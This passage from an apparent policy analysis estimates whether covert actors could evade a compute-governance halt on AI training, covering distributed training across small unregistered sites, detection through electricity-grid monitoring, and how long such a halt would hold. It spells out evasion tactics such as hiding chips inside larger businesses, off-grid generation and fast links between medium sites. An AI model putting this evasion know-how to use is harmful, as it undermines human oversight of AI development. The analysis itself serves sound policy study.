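Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a public simulator to test whether a developer could break the draft's rules using only sites that are each below the registration threshold. The main scenario assumes that the authorities are actively looking for violations, and that each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit-per-second connection with a delay of a tenth of a second. Rahman considers only pretraining because it is the hardest stage to distribute.

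The run may last up to 740 days. This comes from Epoch AI's formula for the longest worthwhile run,

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending),

where each term is a continuous yearly growth rate. Current trends give about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under a halt hardware would improve by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and budgets by 3 percent, which gives the 740 days.

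The simulator then multiplies the operations the network performs by up to four factors, each between 0 and 1:

- *Drift between exchanges.* This factor is 1 − α × log10(H). For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so taking 50 steps between exchanges wastes about 9 percent of the computation.
- *Compression.* Rahman sets this at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
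- *Averaging over many copies.* Sites that train on different data pull the model in different directions. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually causes the largest loss.
- *Splitting the model between sites.* This applies only when the model is too large for one site.

The simulator's final adjustment is for model size. A network of small sites can perform a lot of computation but may have to use it to train a small model on far more text than is efficient. The simulator therefore estimates how much computation a well-designed run in a single cluster would have needed to produce a model of the same quality.

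Rahman fitted the simulator's main factors to published experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies. The results extrapolate from those experiments by 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of copies. Covenant-72B, which came out after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, provided a partial check. Its developers compressed updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, while the simulator had assumed 16-fold compression.

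### Sites and costs

The table gives the cheapest network the simulator found for each target. The last column shows how much computation it would take to train an equally good model in a single cluster.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-cluster equivalent, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
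| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The result in the top row can be estimated without a simulator. One unregistered site with 16 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's cap in 30 months, so two linked sites could reach it in about 19 months even if they wasted a fifth of their work. This would almost certainly work, since developers have already trained models across far more than two sites.

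The bottom rows are less alarming than the paper's conclusion suggests. Rahman writes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. But going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120 and the single-cluster equivalent by only about three, to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what it took to train GPT-4. Rahman argues that this measure penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily, since developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. But the largest network would train its model on 51 times the efficient amount of text, which is far more than moderate overtraining.

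The 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s. In one building, at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips could perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations in the same 740 days, roughly enough to match today's frontier. Dispersing them reduces the total to 10^26 operations, mostly because the sites have to split the model and wait for data over slow links.

A developer could reduce this loss by paying for better connections. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman finds that links of 1 gigabit a second cut the network from 34 sites to 16 and the cost from $31 million to $13 million. At 10 megabits a second, the same run would need 3,082 sites and cost $2.8 billion. Governments could hardly impose a limit that low without slowing down everyone's internet. Each of the 34 sites would contain about $900,000 of hardware but need less than 40 megabits a second, so ordinary broadband would be enough.

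These costs cover only hardware, at normal prices. If scarcity during a halt raised chip prices tenfold, the 34-site network would cost about $310 million. Rahman also assumes the developer has two years, though the 34 sites would pass the 10^24 cap within about three months.

### A limit on memory

The MIRI draft originally set its registration threshold by computing capacity alone, which left a loophole for older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s have about the same computing capacity as 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. Rahman estimates that the A100s could train a model with about 240 billion weights, compared with 91 billion for the H100s.

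MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a change to close this gap. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so an unregistered site could have at most 16 A100s. MIRI calculated that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also estimates that the same quality would take five times as many sites, but puts the extra cost at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The lower figure is safer to use because Rahman ties it to a specific run size.

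The memory limit's effect also depends heavily on the target training run. The cheapest networks for 10^24 FLOP, GPT-5 and 10^26 FLOP all use sites with 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and so don't exceed the new limit. The limit therefore doesn't help protect the MIRI draft's cap or add to the cost of the largest networks in the table. It does affect the runs in between, where chips with more memory had been the cheapest choice.

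Forcing a developer to use more sites also increases the number of people who could reveal the project. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, which would be hard to conceal. But Rahman's largest network has fewer than 5,000 sites, and a few trusted people could run the two sites needed to exceed the cap.

Rahman expects a chip registry with location checks to be very effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programs high against private groups but low against states, whose employees are harder to reach, and rates the memory limit and challenge inspections medium against both. Internet traffic monitoring gets a very low rating because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes would not stand out.

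Someone could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each account below the reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that the companies could catch this by verifying their customers' identities and sharing records of large jobs. The paper assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. Its method seems well suited to a halt, because inspectors would already be monitoring those companies, but it wouldn't reveal undeclared, privately owned chips.

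### Where the extrapolation could fail

Nobody has published a DiLoCo run with hundreds of copies of a large model, so the simulator's estimates for the bigger networks could be far off.

These estimates may be too favorable to the developer. Rahman assumes an unlimited supply of good training text, although a run of 10^26 FLOP would need tens of trillions of tokens. Splitting a model over eight sites might also waste more computation than expected. Rahman's cautious assumptions about this loss roughly halve the useful output of a 2,000-site network.

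Small errors may also build up over a long run. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated DiLoCo with updates compressed to 4 bits per weight. The compression raised the model's final error by 1.8 percent after 40 rounds but by 86 percent after 640. A short test would have missed this problem, though a simple change that kept the copies consistent removed it. Reddy's model had only 22,000 weights. A model with 70 million tolerated one bit per weight early in training, but nobody has measured how many bits per weight a large language model needs near the end.

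The estimates could also be too pessimistic, because they cover only existing methods. Covenant-72B alone led Rahman to raise the assumed compression almost tenfold. Epoch AI and Rahman rely on the same DiLoCo scaling experiments but reach quite different results for large networks. Epoch AI's rule implies that 625 sites would need about 3.5 times as much computation as a single cluster, while Rahman's simulator gives 6.6 times.

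Orion-100B suggests that splitting a model over fast connections can work better than the bottom rows of Rahman's table imply. Its chips ran at 31 percent of their rated speed over links of roughly 1 gigabit a second. But each machine had only one A100, and a site with 16 H100s would process data 50 to 100 times as fast, so it would need a much faster link to keep up.

The finding that two small sites could break the 10^24 cap holds however these uncertainties are resolved, but whether thousands of such sites could approach the frontier depends heavily on them.

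### Consumer graphics cards

Most proposals for controlling AI chips leave out gaming graphics cards. The MIRI draft's memory limit doesn't apply to them either, because they use ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Such cards have already trained a model, Pluralis-8B. According to *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, the 330 machines trained it in 40 days, joining and leaving as their owners wished. The network was 63 percent as efficient as a group of H100s in one data center, and the model was almost as good as one trained in a data center. Each machine held only part of the model, so no card needed enough memory for all of it.

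The run took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. If efficiency stayed the same, about 1,400 such machines could reach the 10^24 cap in a year. Volunteer networks have been far larger. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have completed a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

A public network is easy to find because it has to advertise for members, and governments could order its organizers to stop. A company that bought a few thousand gaming cards would be harder to notice because nobody tracks them. However, completing a 10^27 FLOP training run within a year would take about 1.4 million machines like those in the Pluralis network. Governments could extend registration to large collections of gaming cards, but this would also cover animation studios and cryptocurrency miners.

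### A few medium-sized sites

A government running a covert project is already breaking the agreement and only needs to avoid being caught, so it has no particular reason to stay below 16 chips per site. It could use a few medium-sized sites with much better connections. The table divides 40,000 H100s among different numbers of sites, using Epoch AI's rule for the loss from adding sites.

| Sites | H100s per site | Computation needed, compared with one site | Time to match a run of 10^27 FLOP |
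|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 1 | 1 year |
| 8 | 5,000 | 1.5 times | 1.5 years |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2 times | 2 years |
| 400 | 100 | 3.2 times | 3.2 years |

The estimate for 400 sites is probably too low, because 100 H100s don't have enough memory for a model of the most efficient size, though sites with 1,000 or more do. The estimate for eight sites is the most reliable, because the experiments behind the rule had at most 16 copies. Rahman's figures imply that a slightly larger stock of H100s would need about 30 years if it were split among sites with only 16 chips and household connections.

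Fast links between medium-sized sites are already on the market. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of optical fiber and presents them to customers as one cluster. In Reddy's simulation, one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometer fiber could carry an update for a trillion-weight model in about seven seconds. Many governments control telecommunications companies that could provide such a connection without attracting attention.

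Finding one site would not necessarily stop the run either. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets the remaining sites continue training when one drops out. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that failed at random, the chips spent 86 percent of their time on useful work when divided into 16 independent groups, compared with 40 percent when they all had to stay synchronized. Inspectors who shut down one of eight equal sites would remove an eighth of the project's chips, though they might also capture staff and records that led to the other sites.

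The limits on unregistered clusters would make all of these medium-sized sites illegal but wouldn't help inspectors find them. Forty sites of 1,000 H100s would each draw only about 1 megawatt, and inspectors probably couldn't spot any of them in satellite images.

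## Finding small sites through their electricity use

A site too small for satellites to recognize still needs power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether the United States could find such sites through its electricity grid, even those with only 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone own without registering. A site with its own electricity meter is fairly easy to spot, but if it shares a meter with a much larger business, inspectors would have to look for it by visiting large businesses at random.

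### A steady 26 kilowatts

Each H100, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt (kW). Cooling adds another 30 to 110 percent, and Parshall assumes 60, so a site with 16 chips draws

16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW.

The average American home uses about 1.2 kW, so the site draws as much power as about 20 homes. It also draws that power day and night, because every idle hour is lost computing time.

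That practically rules out houses. The transformer on a residential street can carry about 25 to 50 kW, and the site would take at least half of that. The house would probably also need a second air conditioner that ran all winter. Utilities already notice much smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, a seventh of what the site would use.

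### Sites with their own meter

Commercial buildings are more plausible. The United States has about 21 million commercial and industrial meters, and most are smart meters that record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes. Officials could begin by setting aside the small customers, since only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. For the rest, they could calculate

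load factor = average load ÷ highest load.

A typical business has a load factor (average power use divided by peak use) of about 0.5, while a training site's would be close to 1. Parshall examined 796 real buildings averaging 50 kW or more, and only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to visit. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different. An operator could imitate a normal business by training only half the time, but would need twice as many chips and sites.

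Utilities can also measure electricity use further up the grid, on feeders, the power lines that run from a local substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, each with three wires carrying around 2 MW apiece. Most have a monitor that cuts the power if there is a fault. When a 16-chip site switches on, the reading at that monitor jumps by 26 kW.

The jump is harder to detect when other equipment is switching on and off. Parshall used recordings from Caltech's campus grid. At a point carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 30 to 53 kW about once a day, so a training site could easily start up unnoticed in the daytime. At night, the site's 26 kW jump was seven to eight times the usual variation. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line removed much of the background and made the site stand out by day as well,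 though the largest ordinary jumps were still nearly as big.

Feeder data might also show the repeating pattern in power use during training, which had a cycle of 10 to 16 seconds in the small jobs Parshall used. Parshall added recordings of these jobs to the Caltech data and ran a detector on the result. The detector found the pattern in almost every hour when the site took all its power from one of the three wires, but the background mostly hid it when the site drew equally from all three, and the operator can choose the wiring. False alarms are a bigger problem, because Parshall set the detector to raise about one a day on each line, which would mean 6 million a month across the country's feeders. Feeder data could support a suspicion about a particular site, but a national search would have to start from customers' meters.

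### Hiding behind a larger customer

An operator can avoid these tests by putting the chips inside a larger business and letting that business pay the electricity bill. Sixteen chips would add 5 percent to the power use of a factory that averages 500 kW, which a new machine could explain. Parshall assumes that officials would notice an addition of 20 percent or more. To avoid notice, the host must therefore use at least five times as much power as the chips, or about 128 kW for 16 of them. Roughly 235,000 places in the United States use that much.

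Since meter data can't show which of them are hiding something, inspectors would choose at random. Suppose that a training run uses S sites hidden among N possible hosts, and that inspectors visit k hosts. Each site escapes with probability 1 − k/N, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − k/N)^S. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, inspectors need

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S)).

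Parshall estimates that 131 sites of 16 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years, which is about the longest run worth starting under a halt. The formula gives 5,300 visits over the two years, or about 2,650 a year. The table shows the results for other runs and larger sites.

| Run | Sites of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Sites of 128 chips | Inspections a year | Sites of 2,048 chips | Inspections a year |
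|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 2 | 8,200 | 1 | 330 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 18 | 1,600 | 1 | 330 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 174 | 180 | 12 | 80 |

The largest training runs are the easiest to catch because they need the most sites, which makes a random visit more likely to find one. Using larger sites doesn't help, because few businesses are large enough to hide them. Fewer than 1,000 places in the country could conceal 2,048 chips, which draw 3.3 MW.

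Electricity use can help find medium-sized sites, which satellites would probably miss. Parshall's figures imply that about 1,700 places could hide a site of 1,024 chips. If a covert project had 40 such sites in the United States, about 60 random inspections of these places a year would probably find at least one.

For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. That figure may be a little high now, since the trade magazine ISHN reports that the administration's 2026 budget proposal planned for 24,929. Finding a 10^25 run spread over 16-chip sites would take almost as many visits as OSHA makes in a year, while finding a 10^26 run would take about a tenth as many.

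Random inspections could not enforce the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Two sites of 16 chips are enough to exceed it, and for two sites the formula gives 91,000 inspections a year, which would cover more than three-quarters of all possible hosts.

The table shows far fewer sites than the 4,706 that Rahman's study found a 10^26 run would need. Parshall used Rahman's simulator but assumed internet connections ten times as fast, reduced the penalty for averaging many copies of a model, and let the operator ignore the draft's limit on memory. If Rahman's figure is right, about 75 inspections a year would be enough. If the operator obeyed the memory limit, the same run would need 298 sites in Parshall's version, and the number of inspections needed would fall from 2,650 a year to 1,170.

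With this many sites, an inspection schedule that gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one over two years gives an even chance of finding one within the first six months. The first site might then lead inspectors to the others.

Insiders could also reveal the sites. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one visit a year from a hardware technician, so 131 sites would keep one or two technicians busy. Electricians and maintenance workers might notice the equipment too.

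### Less favorable assumptions

The figures so far assume that inspectors know the size of the sites they are looking for. If they don't, they have to search for every size at once, including small sites hidden inside very large businesses. Parshall calculates how many inspections a year this would take at three levels of confidence.

| Run | 90% chance of finding a site | 95% chance | 99% chance |
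|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33,100 | 40,000 | 52,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5,350 | 6,750 | 9,800 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

How certain inspectors need to be depends on what a violator stands to gain. Parshall assumes that a rational violator goes ahead only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

A 95 percent chance of being caught deters anyone who values the secret model at less than 19 times the penalty. Raising the chance to 99 percent deters people who value it at up to 99 times the penalty, and requires less than 50 percent more inspections. Even that might not deter someone who expects the model to bring enormous wealth or power.

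The main figures also assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which an operator could move with a day's warning or pass off as ordinary ones. About 116,000 American commercial buildings have a room for servers, so finding servers in a basement would prove nothing. If half the visits to the right buildings fail, inspectors need twice as many visits to find a training run spread over many sites. For a run at a single site, they need more than four times as many, because they have to keep returning to buildings they have already searched.

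Officials might also fail to notice a site that adds more than 20 percent to a customer's load. Parshall tested a simple check on 804 real meters, flagging any customer whose monthly use rose by at least 20 percent and stayed up for six months. After adding the load of a training site to each meter, Parshall estimated that the check would miss between 17 and 26 percent of such sites. These misses nearly double the number of random inspections needed. If inspections also fail half the time, the total rises to about 10,000 a year for a 10^26 run and about 90,000 for a 10^25 run.

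The same check flagged 17 of the 804 meters when Parshall had added nothing. At that rate, officials would have about 26,000 false leads to check among the 1.2 million American accounts that average at least 26 kW, on top of the random inspections. They could probably dismiss many with a phone call or a look at building permits. Better software should reduce both kinds of error, but nobody has measured by how much.

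Newer chips make the sites harder to find. An air-cooled server with eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, draws 18 kW including cooling. Nvidia's liquid-cooled equipment can provide the capacity of 16 H100s with about 15 kW. Parshall thinks this gives violators little benefit, partly because liquid cooling requires specialized equipment. But most of the world's AI chips are less than a year old, so a violator today would more likely have B200s than H100s. Based on how the number of customers grows as the load falls, a drop from 26 to 18 kW would increase the number of possible hosts, and therefore of inspections, by around 40 percent.

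### Cannabis growers in British Columbia

The best precedent for such a search comes from western Canada, where indoor cannabis growers ran rows of powerful lamps and often bypassed their electricity meters. According to *Smart Metering program*, a fact sheet from the provincial utility BC Hydro, more than 60 percent of growing operations were stealing power, which cost other customers about $100 million a year. Parshall estimates from police records that the lamps at a typical site stealing power drew between 20 and 32 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. At the peak there would have been 3,000 to 4,800 such sites, or fewer if fans and air conditioning also used a lot of power.

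BC Hydro installed smart meters and then began comparing what went into each feeder with what customers paid for:

unbilled electricity = electricity entering the feeder − total on customers' meters − normal losses.

The comparison shows only which area is losing power, so crews then had to find the illegal connections on the ground, the Invermere Valley Echo reported. The equipment was cheaper than expected. According to BC Hydro's *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Quarterly Update Report No. 20* (2015), the company had planned 30,000 measurement points but decided that 9,000 would be enough, and that it could use devices already on its lines or planned for them.

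BC Hydro estimated that electricity theft fell by more than 80 percent, from about 850 gigawatt-hours a year to an expected 175 or less. An opposition politician accused the utility of inflating the original figure to justify the cost of its smart meters. Reimer (2016), a BC Hydro executive, rejected the accusation in *Letter from Greg Reimer* and cited a university study that supported the estimate. The Tyee (2018) reported that police requests to the utility for customers' bills had fallen by 90 percent since 2014. A police spokeswoman said there could be many reasons for the drop but that smart meters had definitely made it harder to steal power.

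Feeder measurements explain only part of the drop in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro did not finish setting up the feeder comparison until late 2015, according to its *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Quarterly Update Report No. 23* (2016). Most of the early reduction must have come from the smart meters themselves and the software that analyzed their data.

The comparison also finds only electricity that nobody pays for. If the owner of an AI site pays the bill, the site adds the same amount to the feeder reading and to the customers' meters, so the difference between them doesn't change. An AI developer would have little reason to steal electricity, since 26 kW costs roughly $30,000 a year at American commercial prices and the chips cost about $500,000. British Columbia is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of loads of this size when their owners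 bypass the meter, but it doesn't show that a utility could find paying customers hidden behind larger ones.

The growers also adapted to being watched. According to Reimer's letter, theft rose sharply in the years after a new law let local governments obtain lists of homes with high electricity use. Growers who stole their power stayed off those lists. If officials screened commercial meters for AI chips, operators would have a similar reason to share premises with larger businesses.

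### Legal limits on meter data

Privacy law can stop a utility from telling police about suspicious electricity use. In Electricity Forum's *BC Hydro shows zero tolerance for pot growers*, published before the province changed its law, a company spokeswoman said that BC Hydro knew of growers who paid their bills, but that it could not report them to the police. Even after installing smart meters, BC Hydro told Arrow Lakes News that it could share customers' information only when the law required it. In California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the lists that Sacramento's utility gave to police.

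A search for AI chips would raise fewer of these objections because it could leave homes out. Parshall notes that American courts protect businesses from searches less strongly than homes, and that officials can use administrative warrants, which allow inspections without evidence of a crime. Hourly electricity totals also reveal little about what a business is doing. But random inspections would send officials into thousands of businesses under no suspicion, and many owners would presumably object.

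Governments would also have to order the search, because utilities have no financial reason to investigate a company that pays the commercial rate. Almost all the hidden loads in Parshall's list of precedents involved theft or a business running on a household account, so the utility was losing money and had its own reason to investigate.

### Off-grid power and states that run their own grid

Parshall's analysis leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators could make it look normal. A small diesel generator can supply 26 kW, but it would burn around 180 liters a day. Someone with two sites could manage to supply that fuel, but an operator with 131 would need almost 24,000 liters a day. Off-grid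 power is therefore most useful for hiding the smallest violations, which random inspections couldn't catch anyway.

Some large factories have their own power plants, which could divert tens of megawatts to hidden chips. Parshall points out that this would leave gaps in a plant's records, because American owners have to report how much they generate and grid operators meter how much the owners sell. The check works because the owner doesn't control the records kept by others.

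A government running a covert project might be able to alter meter readings, remove a host from the list of large customers or warn the host before inspectors arrived. It could also put the chips on a military base with its own power supply. Foreign inspectors could ask to install their own meters, but few governments would agree, because the inspectors would need access to thousands of substations and would learn how much power every base and weapons factory used.

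In a joint halt, the method would therefore be most useful to governments policing their own companies and citizens. Companies and citizens are also the violators most likely to need many small sites, since they have no state to protect a larger one. The United States and China would each still have to trust the other to search for these sites within its own borders.

The number of inspections needed in China is also unknown, because Parshall counted buildings and factories only in the United States. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and a larger share of it goes to industry, so it probably has many more places that could hide a site. Still, detecting a run of 10^27 FLOP might take no more than a few thousand random visits a year. The United States could reasonably demand that many if its inspectors could choose from every large building in China, including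 military ones.

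## Estimating how long the halt would hold

Chip counts, satellite searches and random inspections would each miss some chips, and a covert project might start with tens or hundreds of thousands of them. If governments stop production, the project will gain few new chips and slowly lose old ones as they fail. But as methods improve, it will also need less computation, and the halt will last only until its remaining chips can supply enough.

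Holding time is the time until a covert project could pass the pre-halt frontier. Because a project that only just passes it would have a model only slightly better than one already known, the estimates below also give the time until the project could get well ahead, defined as 15 times beyond the frontier in computation, adjusted for better algorithms. That is about one year of progress at the pre-halt pace, since developers increase their training computation about fivefold a year and better algorithms make each operation worth about three times as much.

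### How fast algorithms would improve

The time it takes for the computation behind a given capability to fall by a factor F is

years = ln(F) ÷ ln(yearly improvement).

A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train when the halt begins would take only 10^25 if training became 100 times more efficient. That would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled every year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, or 11.4 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. The table also shows how many H100s could train an equally good model in one year, starting from 40,000 when the halt begins.

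| Yearly improvement | Years for a hundredfold reduction | H100s needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 165 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 1,250 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 5,300 |
| 1.1-fold | 48 | 25,000 |

After five years at the historical rate, the chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building. At 1.5-fold a year, they would still need a site of about 8.5 megawatts, including cooling, though that is slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably.

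A halt should slow algorithmic progress, especially if it bans algorithmic research, as the MIRI draft does. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.01 to 1.12 a year. Progress would probably be faster than that, because a covert project would recruit good researchers and could start with the most promising ideas.

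Rahman's study of distributed training assumes that algorithms would improve 1.5-fold a year under a halt, a bit more than a third of the historical pace on a logarithmic scale. A member of the AI Futures Project gave a similar estimate for a world that had dismantled its chip factories. There, a covert project with 100,000 chips gains a factor of 10 to 100 from better algorithms in about ten years, or 1.26-fold to 1.58-fold a year. Neither estimate is based on measurement, since nobody has ever banned this kind of research.

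Compliance with such a ban would be hard to check. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in two days. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and the value of some of the most important innovations changes with the size of the training run. A small group could keep finding ideas, but it would need far more chips to learn which ones matter for frontier models.

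Progress can also come in jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could come with little warning, and a method outside deep learning might need far fewer chips. One participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposal, says that new architectures needing much less computation than frontier models seem to be rare. If so, the halt is less likely to collapse suddenly in any given year, but the risk adds up over decades.

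A covert project could also improve its AI by using leaked or published research. The deal in *AI 2040* lets companies keep developing AI but requires them to publish their algorithms, so a covert project could read nearly everything they discovered. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wants permitted progress to come mainly from adding chips, which a covert project can't get from published research. Under a full research ban, there would be less to leak, but governments could still undermine the ban by running secret programs and failing to protect the results.

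### Help from existing AI models

A covert project would also have today's AI models, which can already do some of the research. Scher notes that frontier companies are working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' jobs, and expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on ordinary computers. A covert project could use them to get by with fewer people, which would make the secret easier to keep.

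If AI doubled the historical pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for training would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a hundredfold reduction would take just over two years. A covert project probably couldn't keep up that pace, because it would have to split its few chips between running its AI models and testing the ideas they produced.

How much AI can help research depends on what limits that research. Copies of an existing model could replace a large laboratory if the limit is the number of good researchers, but extra researchers would mostly wait for results if the limit is computing power for experiments. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far computing power limits frontier research, and that work on automated research has reached different answers.

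### Better chips and failing chips

Parshall uses a current improvement rate of 1.37-fold a year for chip performance at a given price. A covert project benefits only if it can get the new chips, through smuggling or a secret production line. If governments have closed the factories and kept the existing stock under control, better designs don't help the project.

One reader argued in the online discussion of AI 2040 that a long shutdown should also ban research into more efficient chips. Otherwise, if the agreement broke down after a few decades, developers would restart with much better hardware, and AI could advance faster than if nobody had stopped.

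Meanwhile the hidden chips would wear out, though there is little evidence on how fast. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. Some of those repairs would be for cables or power supplies, and others would get the chip working again, so his estimate suggests that no more than about 6 percent of chips fail permanently each year. At that rate, 73 percent of the chips would be left after five years and 54 percent after ten. Another reader of AI 2040 believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half failed in that time, the yearly loss would be 13 percent.

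At either rate, chips fail far too slowly to stop a project in its first few years, but wear matters if algorithms also improve slowly. If algorithms improve by 10 percent a year and 6 percent of the chips fail each year, the project's effective capacity grows by only about 3 percent a year.

### The longest run worth starting

A developer who starts training early gets more time, while one who waits can use better methods. Suppose the developer must finish by a fixed date, and that the value of a year's computing grows at a continuous rate g while it waits. A run of length T then achieves an amount proportional to

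T × e^(−g × T),

because starting T years before the deadline means giving up T years of improvement. This is largest when T = 1 ÷ g, the formula Rahman uses, where g is the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending.

Parshall gives current yearly growth as 1.37-fold for hardware, 3-fold for software and 3.5-fold for spending. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. The longest worthwhile training run is one year divided by this sum, or about 4.5 months. With the slower growth Rahman assumes for a strict halt, the sum is 0.49 and the longest worthwhile run is about two years.

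A covert project with a fixed stock of chips and no way to buy more would gain only from better software. Its longest worthwhile training run would be about two and a half years if software improved 1.5-fold a year, or 11 months if it improved 3-fold a year. These estimates leave out the risk of discovery, which might lead a cautious project to finish sooner.

A company that trained a model for two and a half years in today's market would finish far behind its competitors. During a halt, a covert project would have no legal competitors, so it could train on the same chips for several times as long as a company would and get more out of a small stock. The longer training would also give inspectors more time to find the chips.

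### Enough chips for a large run, too few for research

With 100,000 H100s, a covert project could do about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. It could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months and one of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, probably close to today's frontier, in about 19 months. With today's methods, the larger run would only produce a model about as good as today's frontier models. The project would need better methods to get far beyond them with the same chips.

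Suppose the project used half its chips for experiments, which would give it 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year. That is enough for more than a million experiments of 10^21 FLOP, the scale at which researchers developed about half of the innovations in the study Scher cites. But it is enough for only about 30 tests that each use 1 percent of the compute of a frontier run, or three that use 10 percent. The project could therefore test many ideas at small scale but would often have to guess which would work at full size.

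Frontier companies have far more room for mistakes than a covert project would, because they have more compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI alone was using between 1.6 and 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though some of them were serving customers. In AI 2040, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world uses around 100 million for AI research. The AI Futures Project gives this 200-fold gap as its main reason for expecting the covert project to be slow.

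### Low, middle and high cases

These figures are enough for a rough calculation of holding time. At any date, the best model a project could finish is worth

chips in the final run × 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP × years of training × (yearly improvement)^(years before the run starts).

The last factor converts the total into what it would have been worth with the methods available when the halt began. All six cases below share these assumptions:

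- The halt begins in December 2026, when the frontier is at 4 × 10^27 FLOP.
- The project knows the best methods from before the halt but has to train its model from scratch.
- It uses half its chips for the final run and half for everything else, including experiments.
- Six percent of its chips fail each year.
- It starts the final run on whatever date lets it finish soonest.
- Nobody stops it.

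In a joint halt, the project needs a year to hide and install its chips and gets no new ones. A country that openly refuses to join can start immediately in its existing data centers. For China, the table adds 500,000 H100-equivalents a year from domestic production, a rate assumed not to grow.

| Case | Chips at the start, H100-equivalents | Yearly algorithmic improvement | Time to pass the frontier | Time to get 15 times beyond it |
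|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint halt, low | 600,000 | 3-fold | 1.2 years | 3 years |
| Joint halt, middle | 100,000 | 1.5-fold | 3.4 years | 11 years |
| Joint halt, high | 40,000 | 1.1-fold | 12 years | Effectively never |
| Imposed on China, low | 2.8 million | 3-fold | 6 weeks | 1.4 years |
| Imposed on China, middle | 1.1 million | 2-fold | 3.5 months | 2.3 years |
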